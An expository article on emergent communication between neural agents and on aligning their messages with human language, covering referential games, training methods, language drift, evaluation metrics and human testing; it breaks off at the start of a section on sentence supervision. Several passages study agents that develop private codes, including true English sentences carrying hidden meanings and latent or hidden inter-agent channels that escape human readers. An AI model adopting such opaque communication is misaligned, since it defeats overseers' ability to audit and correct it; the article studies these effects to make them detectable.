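# Aligning the messages of communicating AI agents with natural language

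## Why messages learned for reward are not human language

Emergent communication arises when artificial agents learn to send each other messages because communicating earns reward. The agents are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the agents do well at a joint task. The symbols they send have no assigned meanings at the start. If training works, the agents develop a protocol that maps situations to messages and messages to actions. This protocol can be meaningless to people even when it is nearly perfect for the task.

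Many researchers in the field have hoped for agents that can communicate with people as well as with each other. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the practical aim as networks that solve problems through such communication. This requires a target language, which is a human language or a human-defined subset of one, such as a list of a hundred object names. Getting agents to use the target language takes deliberate work, because the reward that teaches them to communicate is the same whichever language they use.

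### The two-image game

Most experiments use some version of the referential game, in which a speaker describes a target and a listener must pick it out from other items. The philosopher David Lewis described the ancestor of these games in 1969. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built a version with photographs whose rules fit in four lines:

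1. The game draws two photographs and marks one of them as the target.
2. The speaker receives both photographs, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100.
3. The listener receives the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one.
4. If the listener picks the target, both agents earn 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

The photographs showed 463 everyday things, such as cats, apples and cars, in 20 broad categories. A ready-made image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, which the speaker and the listener each processed with separate weights. The only feedback was whether the listener had picked correctly. A listener that ignored the symbol and guessed would win half the time.

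### Learning through discrete messages

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the final error. Discrete symbols interrupt this calculation because the speaker can send symbol 7 or symbol 8 but nothing in between, so there is no small change in the message to trace through to the listener's answer. Sending a list of continuous numbers would avoid the problem, but as Lazaridou and Baroni point out, it effectively fuses the two agents into one large network. Human language is also made of discrete units, so work that aims at it tends to keep the discrete channel and get around the interruption in one of two ways.

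REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, learns from the outcomes of random draws. The speaker computes a probability for every symbol, draws one and sends it. Once the reward is known, training moves the weights along

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(m | x) ]

where x is the speaker's input, m the symbol drawn, π(m | x) the probability the speaker gave it, and R the reward. In words, a symbol that led to reward becomes more likely in that situation. Implementations often subtract a baseline, such as the running average of past rewards, so that a loss pushes the symbol's probability down. Suppose ten symbols each have probability 0.1, the running average is 0.5, and the speaker draws symbol 7 in a round that ends in a win. The internal score behind symbol 7 rises in proportion to (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45, and the score behind each of the other nine falls in proportion to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After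 a loss the signs reverse. The listener's choice of photograph can learn by the same rule.

Gumbel-Softmax replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. To draw a symbol at random, a program can add a particular kind of noise gₖ to the logarithm of each symbol's probability pₖ and take the largest result. Taking the largest is the step that blocks backpropagation, so the method substitutes a weighted blend of all the symbols:

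wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

A low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on one symbol, while a higher τ gives a softer blend that error signals pass through more easily. But a blend can carry far more information than a single symbol, and agents that train on blends do worse when they have to use real symbols. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, saw success fall by up to 20% for this reason. They addressed this with the straight-through version, which sends the listener only the symbol with the most weight and uses the smooth blend only to compute the correction.

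Havrylov and Titov compared REINFORCE with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax in a harder referential game, with 127 wrong photographs beside the target and messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, which is unsurprising because it has to learn from single samples from an enormous space of messages. It did better than Gumbel-Softmax when messages were one symbol long. The choice of method affects speed and final success but not which language emerges, since both methods train the speaker only on how its symbols affect this particular listener's answers.

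### Why reward does not select English

In a game with ten objects and ten symbols, where the listener chooses among all ten objects, agents can earn full reward with any protocol that gives each object its own symbol. There are ten possible symbols for the first object, nine for the second, and so on, which makes 10! = 3,628,800 such protocols. If the symbols are the English words for the ten objects, only one of these protocols uses every word as an English speaker would.

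The same point holds for agents at any level of skill. Swapping symbols 3 and 7 in both what the speaker sends and how the listener responds leaves the pick and the reward in every round unchanged, so training on reward can't distinguish the two protocols. If the starting weights are random and favour no symbol, chance early in training decides which protocol a run ends with, and the probability that it is the English naming is about one in 3.6 million. A longer run or a bigger network doesn't change those odds, but a bigger vocabulary makes them worse. With 100 symbols for the ten objects, about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ codes give each object its own symbol.

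*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two equally likely states and two symbols. Both agents earn 0.5 on average without communication and 1 with it, and swapping the two symbols gives an equally good code. Separate training runs will therefore generally produce incompatible languages. In the ten-object game, if each run settles on a one-to-one code at random, a speaker from one run and a listener from another will agree on one object in ten on average, the same as guessing.

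Reward does not guarantee that the agents communicate. In *Lecture 4*, a set of game-theory notes from MIT, Wolitzky (2024) defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's messages do not depend on what the sender knows, and the receiver acts on its prior beliefs alone. Such an equilibrium always exists when sending a message does not itself change either agent's reward. In the two-image game, the expected reward in this equilibrium is 0.5. Neither agent can improve on it alone, because the sender gains nothing from informative symbols that the receiver ignores, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to random symbols. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes how learning can reach this state: once the receiver stops conditioning on the sender's behaviour, the sender has no incentive to encode information in that behaviour.

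How serious a trap babbling is remains debatable. Garrido-Merchán holds that the remedy is some way of selecting a better equilibrium, and that a better optimiser will not help. In the simulations of *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), however, a reinforcement learner that started from pure babbling eventually arrived at highly informative messages, though the same reward-driven process could also keep it from reaching the most informative ones. So training can escape babbling, at least in some games, but it arrives at one of many informative codes, and English has no advantage among them.

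### What agents settled on without labels

Lazaridou and colleagues tested two speaker designs in the two-image game. The "agnostic" speaker was a general-purpose network, while the "informed" speaker had a built-in tendency to compare the two images feature by feature. After 50,000 training updates, both succeeded almost every time, but they used the vocabulary very differently.

| Speaker design | Symbols available | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Purity above chance |
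|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 38–58 | 100% | 41–46% | 23–27 points |
| Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32–35% | 17–18 points |
| Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 15 points |
| Agnostic | 10 | 2 | 99% | 20–21% | 15 points |

Purity measures how well the symbols line up with the 20 human categories. The researchers grouped objects by the symbol the speaker most often used for them, then calculated the share of objects that belonged to the largest category in their group. A score of 100% would mean that every group contained objects from only one category.

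Two symbols can be enough for 463 kinds of thing because the listener only has to tell which of two images is the target, and one yes-or-no fact settles that. The agents can fix on a single number in the image lists, say the third. The speaker sends A if the target's third number is the larger of the two and B if it is the smaller, and the listener makes the same comparison. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni, 2016), an earlier pilot, examined the weights of agents restricted to two symbols and found a strategy of this sort. A symbol used that way cannot mean "dog", because the same dog can get A when paired with one picture and B when paired with another.

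The purity scores beat chance in every row, which Lazaridou and colleagues took as tentative evidence of human-like meanings. Even the two-symbol code seemed to separate living from non-living things. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the informed-speaker version of the game and gave the trained agents pairs of random noise images instead of photographs. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues had also tried to force more general meanings by showing the speaker and the listener different pictures of the same kinds of object. Agents trained this way succeeded on noise 87% of the time. For more than 99% of noise pairs, the speaker's most likely symbol changed when the other image became the target, as one would expect if the symbols encode comparisons.

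The speaker's and listener's internal representations agreed almost perfectly on which images were similar (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed only weakly with the original image features (0.33). Two photographs of avocados with similar image features ended up with very different representations, while a cabin in a field and a telephone ended up with nearly identical ones. Bouchacourt and Baroni did not retest the two-symbol speaker, so their result does not directly refute the living/non-living reading, but it makes it hard to treat above-chance purity as a sign that agents have learned names for things.

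### Two older findings on structure and length

Two further experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small recurrent networks, which are very different from current language models. They still show what messages learned for reward lack compared with human language.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, asked whether agents would invent a compositional language, one that builds descriptions from reusable parts as "blue square" does. Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answerer knew the object, a questioner knew which two attributes to find out, and they exchanged single symbols over two rounds. Every version reached 100% on the objects used in training. The differences appeared on objects held back for testing:

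- With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own private code. The questioner got both attributes right for 25.6% of new objects.
- With 3 symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, exactly enough to name every attribute and every value, the agents still did not do so. The same symbol meant different things in different rounds and tasks, and accuracy on new objects was 38.5%.
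- With only 4 symbols for the answerer and its memory wiped between rounds, each symbol finally took on a steady meaning for a given question. Accuracy rose to 74.4%.

Restricting the channel thus produced structure that helped the agents cope with new objects, but the messages were still not English. In the last version, "1" meant blue in answer to a question about colour, though any of the four symbols could have meant blue.

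In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found the opposite pattern in agents' messages in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*. Their speaker had to transmit one of 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others, using up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The successful pairs were more than 99% accurate, but they used the longest messages for the most frequent inputs. Their average message, weighted by frequency, was 29.40 symbols long, compared with 3.68 for common English words and 2.29 for the shortest possible code. The speaker faced no penalty for length, and long messages were easier for the listener network to tell apart, even before any training. When the researchers penalized each symbol, the average fell to 7.22 and frequent inputs got shorter messages, though fewer training runs succeeded.

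Label-free research continues with *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), which adjusts the settings of such games to bring the resulting languages statistically closer to human ones, without any human text in training. This may well improve the languages' structure, but it cannot determine which symbol means what. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes the alignment of these languages with human understanding as a notable gap. Starting with a model already trained on English does not fully solve the problem either. The vision-language models in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) developed special variants of language when prompted to, and these may be opaque to outside observers.

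### Who needs readable messages

Two agents that trained together and will only ever work with each other lose nothing by using a private code. Natural language matters when someone outside the pair, most obviously a human teammate, has to understand the messages. A person who takes the listener's place in the two-image game and receives symbol 7 can only guess which image the speaker meant.

New partner agents are in the same position. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the vast majority of simulations test agents with the partners they trained with, so a high score may show only that the pair has adapted to each other's habits. Cooperating with partners an agent never trained with is called ad hoc teamwork. Garrido-Merchán discusses one way to prepare for it, called other-play, which trains agents with partners whose labels have been randomly shuffled so that relying on any arbitrary labelling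 doesn't help. A human language offers another solution because it is a convention that both sides can learn before they meet.

People who check a system also need messages they can read. *Beyond tokens* (2026) argues for agents exchanging internal activations, but grants that text is essential for debugging, alignment auditing and safety review. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) says that when nobody can tell how or why a communication pattern arose, it is hard to establish what went wrong or who should be held accountable.

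### Two routes to a readable protocol

Agents have to learn human language from something other than task reward, and there are two main approaches. Bottom-up grounding starts with agents that have no language and trains them to use symbols that match human labels or descriptions. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this by alternating the two-image game with lessons in naming objects. The top-down approach starts with a language model pretrained on large amounts of human text and adapts its messages to the task. This model can produce English from the start, but its messages can move away from human language during reward training, which is called language drift.

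In their survey *Emergent Language*, which covers 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) mainly distinguish between agents that develop a language from scratch and agents that acquire one from human material. They also distinguish two ways of supplying the human material: direct examples of correct use, and a limit on how far the agents' messages may diverge statistically from human language.

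Some methods combine learning from reward with learning from human text. Havrylov and Titov trained a speaker that began without language, and added a KL penalty, which penalizes divergence between the speaker's word probabilities and those of a language model trained on human text. This favours messages that look like English. They point out that it does not make words keep their meanings, so "red" may end up referring to something else entirely. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout a protocol would hardly change how English-like its sentences are, so the relabelling problem remains even when the text is fluent. They proposed supervising meaning more directly by also training the speaker to caption images.

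## Deciding what counts as alignment and testing for it

Agents can exchange fluent English that works between them but whose meaning is unclear to a person. The training score doesn't detect this problem because it measures only success with the training partner. Anyone who wants readable messages should therefore choose a test before a training method, and the right test depends on who will read the messages. An engineer who skims a log for obvious faults may need only correct grammar and true statements, but a human teammate has to act on each message and so must draw the same conclusion from it as the agent's usual listener.

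### Three kinds of language drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Its referential game used 10,000 clip-art scenes, many of them featuring two children called Mike and Jenny, with about six human captions each. The speaker sent a sentence about a target scene, and the listener chose between that scene and one other. In the main experiments, the listener learned together with the speaker and is called a joint listener.

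Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. Its measure is the log probability of the message m under a language model trained on human text:

log p(m) = Σᵢ log p(mᵢ | m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log probability of one word given the words before it. If the model gives the four words of a message probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is the natural log of their product, 0.004, which is about −5.5. Sentences from a captioning model that had never trained for reward averaged −8.6. A speaker that trained for reward without any constraint to keep its messages in English averaged −442, and its messages repeated "camping" over and over. Every extra word lowers the sum, so scores should be compared between messages of similar length or averaged per word.

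Semantic drift is a change in literal meaning, so that words no longer fit what they describe. It is measured by log p(m | i), where the model also receives the target image i. A fluent sentence about the wrong scene scores well on log p(m) but badly on log p(m | i). One speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". Its average log p(m | i) was −8.8, compared with −7.7 for the captioning model, so an occasional misused word hardly shows in an average.

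If the target has human captions, a tester can also measure how much of the message appears in them, but counting single words is a weak check. A speaker that produced "mike is jenny on the the tent" had a single-word overlap of 0.78, higher than the captioning model's 0.73. It scored lower than the captioning model only on three-word sequences, with 0.18 against 0.30.

Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a person and the speaker's partner interpret a message. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by subtracting the speaker's success rate with people from its success rate with the listener it was trained with. On difficult pairs of scenes, agents that had invented their own code scored 0.98 with each other and 0.50, the level of chance, with people, which gives a drift of 0.48.

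### True sentences with private meanings

Pragmatic drift can occur without the other two. To show this, Lazaridou and colleagues built a speaker that could only pick from up to five captions people had written for the target scene, so every message was grammatical and true. In the first version, reward training changed only which caption the speaker picked. In the second, it also changed the speaker's image-recognition network, and in the third, it changed those of both agents.

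| What the reward could change in the agents | Success with partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Choice of caption and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of caption and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As more parts trained together, the partners understood each other better, but people understood them worse. In the first row, people did better than the trained listener, so a gap of zero is not a natural baseline. The informative quantity is the change in the gap, here from −0.04 to +0.08. The four-point fall in human success is small and would be 16 rounds if each speaker had 400 human judgements, as in the main comparison. But Lazaridou and colleagues describe it as significant, and the figures move in the same direction at each step.

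In one test round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess, but the joint listener picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target image had darker pixels, but they did not establish which.

Agents restricted to true captions could still develop such a code, because the speaker chooses which true caption to send. A free choice among five captions can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and identifying one of two scenes takes only one. The agents could, for example, learn to mention hats when the target is the darker scene. Scores based only on the sentence and the target can't detect this because they don't account for the other scene or the listener's behavior, so a true caption such as "Mike has a hat" would get full marks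 on all of them.

### Scores that survive relabelling

Some popular scores cannot test for human language at all, because they give the same result when every symbol swaps its meaning with another.

Cluster purity, the measure from the two-image game, does not depend on which symbol stands for which category. If an agent uses symbol 3 for all animals and symbol 7 for all vehicles, purity is perfect, and it stays perfect if the two symbols are swapped. Purity also rises with the number of symbols in use, reaching 100% when every kind of object has its own symbol. Testers can use purity to show that a code groups things roughly as people do if they compare it with chance.

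Topographic similarity measures whether similar things get similar messages. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, call it the most popular metric for compositionality. The calculation takes every pair of objects, measures how far apart the two objects are in their features and how far apart the two messages are, and correlates the ranks of the two lists of distances:

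topsim = Spearman( {d(sᵢ, sⱼ)}, {d(mᵢ, mⱼ)} ) over all pairs i < j

The distance between messages is often the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. For example, the messages AX, AY, BX and BY could describe a blue square, a blue circle, a red square and a red circle, with the first symbol for colour and the second for shape. Objects that differ in one feature then have messages that differ in one symbol, and the score is 1. If the messages are assigned to the same objects in the order AX, BY, BX, AY, the score falls to −0.5. But an agent that calls every blue thing "red" and every red thing "blue" still scores 1.

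Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shaping Shared Languages* that a compositional language can also score low on this measure because it has synonyms or flexible word order. They report a separate measure for each.

General resemblance to human text has the same limit. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, the best invented languages scored higher than a Hindi corpus on a benchmark of similarity to human language, although Hindi was an outlier and the other human languages scored well above the invented ones.

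### Comparison with reference sentences

Scores that compare a message with a human sentence about the same situation do change under relabelling. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the message's words and short word sequences also occur in one or more reference sentences, and lowers the score of messages that are too short. It is easy to compute and repeatable, but it rewards shared wording more than shared meaning. If the reference is "Mike is next to the red tent", the message "Mike is next to the blue tent" matches six words out of seven but names the wrong tent. "A boy stands beside a crimson shelter" is a fair paraphrase but shares no words with the reference.

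Cosine similarity is more tolerant of paraphrase. A language model turns the message and the reference into embeddings u and v, lists of numbers placed so that similar sentences lie close together, and the score is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score depends on the embedding model, and sentences on one topic often score close together even when they disagree. "The tent is left of the tree" and "the tent is right of the tree" may score high even though they send a listener to different places. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret until the tester also compares the message with references for other situations, particularly ones that differ in the detail the listener needs.

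Neither score accounts for the listener, but both are useful for catching structural and semantic drift during training, when asking people about every version of a speaker would be too slow.

### Whether the listener uses the message

A message can carry information that the receiver doesn't use. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Most measures in the work it reviewed captured only positive signalling.

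Their experiment used a simple game. Each round, two agents saw a fresh table of rewards for every combination of their actions, exchanged symbols and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured how much each agent's symbol revealed about its own next action, using the mutual information

I(A; M) = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / ( p(a) p(m) ) ]

which is zero when action a and message m are unrelated. With two actions per agent it came to 0.202, against 0.001 for random symbols, and the agents looked as if they were announcing their plans. Then Lowe and colleagues trained new agents whose messages never arrived, because a random symbol replaced each one on the way. The score was 0.198, practically the same.

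The correlation came from the agents' design. One network produced both the action and the message from shared internal layers, so situations that led to different actions tended to lead to different symbols too. Agents whose message-producing part was untrained still scored 0.171, while agents with separate networks for acting and messaging scored 0.028.

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. It measures how the receiver's action probabilities change when each possible message is forced in turn and the situation is held fixed. Suppose two messages are equally common, and a listener chooses the left image with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The mutual information between message and choice is 0.53 bits. If the probability is 0.9 after both messages, the mutual information is zero. In the original game, changing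 the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the two-action rounds and in 99.9% of the eight-action rounds.

This problem is less serious in a plain referential game, where a listener that ignores the message can do no better than chance. Lazaridou and Baroni say the difficulty arises in richer environments, where agents can also learn from what they see and communication is secondary.

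Deleting messages in a trained system is a poor test of whether the agents rely on them. A network may fail on blank input because it wasn't trained on it, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without it. An alternative that takes less computation is to replace each message with a real one from a different round, which keeps the form of the input but removes the relevant content.

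*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applied this swap to language models that send each other latent messages, which are vectors of internal activations, instead of text. On a set of competition mathematics problems, adding the channel raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 15 points. When the message came from a different problem, 8.3 of those points remained, so only the other 6.7 depended on what the sender had worked out about the problem at hand (95% interval 0.4 to 12.5, with 60 problems). On easier arithmetic problems, the channel lowered accuracy by 1.0 point overall, combining a loss of 6.2 points from receiving any message with a gain of 5.2 from receiving the right one. The same swap works for messages in English.

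A more specific test is to change a single fact. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) alters one entry in the sender's table and leaves the receiver's own information unchanged. If the receiver relies on the message's content, its answer should change to the one the altered entry implies.

### Codes that only machines can read

A listener may rely heavily on messages that describe nothing a person would recognise. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) observes that one easy way for agents to win an image game is to develop something like a hash code, a short fingerprint computed from low-level image content. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents succeeded on random noise, which suggested that they were using a code of this sort.

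*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the noise result with a newer image-recognition network and messages of two symbols. Agents trained only on photographs still communicated above chance about pure noise. During training, the two agents' internal representations of the images became more like each other and less like the original image features. Topographic similarity was higher when the representations were more alike (a correlation of 0.84), so a rise in that score may partly reflect two networks adapting to each other.

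The researchers then penalized the agents for moving away from the image features. Topographic similarity rose and the agents did as well as before on photographs, but they could still communicate about noise. They also did no better on pairs that require understanding relations, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. Higher topographic similarity was therefore no evidence that the messages expressed human concepts. Noise is a useful control in any image game, since high success on it shows that the code does not depend on recognisable content.

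Machine-readable English can arise even without joint training. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) paired an existing captioning model with an existing image-retrieval model, without training either further. The retriever had to use a caption to find one video frame among ten from the same scene, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. People also did 1,044 of these tasks, with captions by either people or the model.

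| Reader | Captions by people | Captions by the model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| Retrieval model | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The 50% figure is high because the researchers chose the tasks so that the retriever had succeeded on half of them. Over all 1,872 tasks, it found the right frame 27.9% of the time with machine captions and 17.4% with human ones, so it still did better with machine captions, but by a smaller margin. People had also seen the other nine frames and described what set the target apart, while the captioning model saw only the target. This makes the near-chance human result with machine captions less surprising, but it makes the retriever's success with them harder to explain, and Dessì and colleagues could not say how it managed this. They tested one captioner and one retriever, both built on the same image encoder, which may have given the two models common ground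 that people lack.

Pairing a speaker with a listener from another training run can expose a code that only one pair shares, and it is the natural test for ad hoc teamwork. But the captioner and retriever were also trained separately, and the captioner still did far better with the retriever than with people. Machines with similar training can share habits that human readers don't have, even if they have never been paired before.

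A listener trained on human language and then held fixed is a better stand-in for a person. In the clip-art game, its success significantly predicted that of human listeners. It becomes a less reliable stand-in when it also supplies the training reward, because the speaker can adapt to its quirks. One speaker trained that way scored 0.93 with the fixed listener and 0.86 with people.

### Testing with people

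Human listeners provide the most direct evidence, as long as the test shows what counts as good and bad performance. In the clip-art game, Lazaridou and colleagues first had people pick scenes from human captions. On difficult pairs, people chose the right scene 81% of the time from a random true caption and 97% of the time from a caption chosen to tell the two scenes apart. A speaker at 80% is therefore about as useful as a person who describes the target without seeing the alternative. The difficulty of the pairs also matters, because on easy pairs every trained speaker scored above 90% with its partner, including the one whose code no person could read.

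The human listeners should be new to the speaker, because people can learn an artificial code, and their success then no longer shows that the messages are in their language. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, 15 people each practised a vocabulary of invented words such as "watopo" and then played a referential game with a language model. They came to communicate reliably in sessions of about 70 minutes. Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from several speakers within a session to limit such learning in their own study.

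A person may also need to reply to the agents, so a test in which humans only listen covers just half of the exchange. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all four pairings of human and AI in the roles of describing and matching pictures, over 356 dialogues. They found that vision-language models could not produce and interpret descriptions interactively well enough for smooth communication.

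Changes in wording over repeated rounds can reveal habits specific to one pair. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other, then built artificial pairs by combining rounds from different conversations about the same shape. Human partners shared more wording than such artificial pairs did, because they had settled on short names together. The agents' wording overlapped as much in the artificial pairs as in the real ones. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds without developing private names, but they used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people. This test compares only wording, so it would miss a private meaning attached to an ordinary sentence.

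When people fail at a task after reading agents' messages, the language may not be at fault. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents that each know the type of one connector, with two types equally likely. Each can truthfully report, in perfect English, a 50% chance that the connectors match, but the two reports together don't show whether they do. The paper's remedy is to compare a reader of the messages with a reader who receives all the underlying evidence. If only the second reader succeeds, the messages left something out or expressed it badly. If both fail, the difficulty is in the reasoning.

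### A test procedure

The checks fit into a sequence that puts the cheap ones first:

1. Measure the listener's reliance on messages. Replace each message with one that the same speaker sent in another round, keep everything else unchanged, and record how far success falls. Then change one relevant fact in the speaker's input and check that the listener's choice changes to match. If neither has any effect, the agents are not using the channel, and the wording of the messages does not matter yet.
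2. Swap partners. Pair the speaker with listeners from separate training runs, and with a fixed listener that learned from human language and never supplied the speaker's reward. A large fall in success points to a private code. The absence of a fall justifies the expense of the next step but cannot replace it.
3. Use people. Give newcomers the same choices as the trained listener, with alternatives similar enough that a vague description fails, and mix in human-written messages for comparison. Report success with the partner and with people side by side. If people will also give the agents instructions, test that direction too. Small differences need many rounds: to detect a fall from 92% to 88% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 880 independent human judgements for each speaker.

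## Grounding messages in human labels during training

Reward doesn't determine which symbol means "dog", but people can fix the meaning by labelling pictures of dogs. The simplest form of bottom-up grounding therefore trains agents both to play a communication game for reward and to learn from pictures that people have named or described. Most of the experiments below date from 2016 to 2021 and used small networks that started without language. Their methods are now outdated for engineering, since a speaker that needs full English usually starts from a pretrained model. The results are still useful because the experiments directly varied the amount and timing of human data, and because the same conflict between human data and reward arises with pretrained speakers.

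### Changing the game before adding labels

Some changes to the game require no labels and make private codes harder to use. In the two-image game, both agents originally saw the same photographs, so they could communicate by comparing low-level details. Lazaridou and colleagues prevented this by showing the agents different photographs of the same two kinds of object. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier.

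| Speaker design | Symbols available | Purity, same photographs (points above chance) | Purity, different photographs (points above chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 41% (23) | 45% (21) |
| Informed | 10 | 32% (17) | 37% (19) |
| Agnostic | 100 | 19% (15) | 23% (7) |
| Agnostic | 10 | 21% (15) | 28% (12) |

Purity rose in every row, as Lazaridou and colleagues had expected. But chance purity, which depends on how often the agents use each symbol, also rose, and the margin over chance fell in three of the four rows. The table is therefore weak evidence that the symbols' meanings became more human-like.

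The new game was also much harder to learn. When Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt both versions, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded with shared photographs and only 19 of 100 with different ones. In the successful runs with different photographs, the agents grouped pictures a little more as people do, though they could still communicate about random noise. On a standardized scale, pictures from the same broad category, such as mammals, had an average similarity of 0.61 in the original image features. In the speaker's representation, this fell to 0.30 after training on shared photographs but rose to 0.75 after training on different ones.

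The image-recognition network also matters. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* used small pictures from ten classes, such as cars and birds, and had the listener find the target among 128. To estimate how much the messages described objects, the paper counted how many of the listener's five top-ranked pictures belonged to the target's class. A listener that always found the target but ranked the rest at random would average about 1.4, and one that ranked purely by class would score 5.

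| Image-recognition network | Success, ordinary pictures | Same class in top five | Success, altered pictures | Same class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on labelled photographs, then fixed | 90% | 1.86 | 48% | 2.14 |
| Random weights, fixed | 93% | 1.69 | 42% | 1.68 |
| Learned during the game | 94% | 1.50 | 72% | 2.00 |

With ordinary pictures, the pretrained network gave the most object-related messages and the lowest success. It had learned from human labels before the game began, so part of the meaning in such experiments comes from people even when the game uses no labels. The "altered" columns give the results when the program cropped and recoloured the picture separately for each agent. This made a code based on exact image details less reliable, and the network that learned during the game then scored nearly as high as the pretrained one on the class measure.

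Another version reached 2.19 with 84% success without human labels. It pretrained the image network on unlabelled pictures and also trained the speaker to predict how far its picture was rotated. All these scores are far from 5, and even a perfect score would not determine which symbol stands for which class.

### Teaching the speaker a hundred names

Lazaridou and colleagues next added human labels to the speaker's training. At each training step, the speaker either played the two-image game or named the object in a photograph, with equal probability. The names covered 100 of the 463 kinds of object, and each of the speaker's 100 symbols corresponded to one name. Both tasks shared an embedding layer, the part of the network that turns image features into the speaker's own representation, so what the speaker learned from naming could carry over to the game. The naming task was not designed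 to improve coordination, and the speaker received no extra reward in the game for using the correct name.

With the lessons, the agents still reached full task success after 10,000 training steps, about half of which were rounds of the game. The speaker used 88 symbols, compared with 38 for the same design without labels. Purity rose from 41% to 70%, and its margin over chance rose from 23 to 37 points.

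Purity doesn't measure whether a symbol carries the right name, so the researchers also checked the labels directly. The target belonged to one of the labelled kinds in 632 test pairs, and the speaker sent exactly the right label in 47% of them, compared with 1% expected by chance. In the rest, it sent a different label even though it had practised the right one. The reward didn't discourage this as long as the listener picked the right picture.

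A follow-up experiment kept the naming lessons but replaced the game's pictures with regions cut out of everyday scenes. For each symbol, the researchers sampled up to three pairs of pictures in which the trained listener had succeeded, for a total of 298. People's own descriptions of the regions included any of the 100 words in only 25 of these pairs, so the speaker usually had no exact word for what it saw. Ten people then saw each pair with the speaker's word and chose the picture more related to it. They chose the target 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is the rate expected if people understood the word in about 36% of the pairs and guessed blindly in the rest.

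Many of the successes relied on association. For a picture of the sea, the speaker sent "dolphin", and all ten people chose the right picture. For a picture of land it sent "fence", and eight out of ten did. The speaker had no word for sea, but photographs of dolphins usually contain water, which probably explains why its representations of the two kinds of picture ended up close together. People made the same connection from their own knowledge. A word like "dolphin" works when only one of two pictures shows water, but it would fail among ten beach scenes, and someone reading a log of the messages would wrongly expect the picture to contain a dolphin.

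### From names to sentences

Havrylov and Titov compared two ways of supervising messages of several words. Indirect supervision only makes the messages statistically similar to English, while direct supervision uses captions. Both experiments used their game in which the target picture appears with 127 wrong ones.

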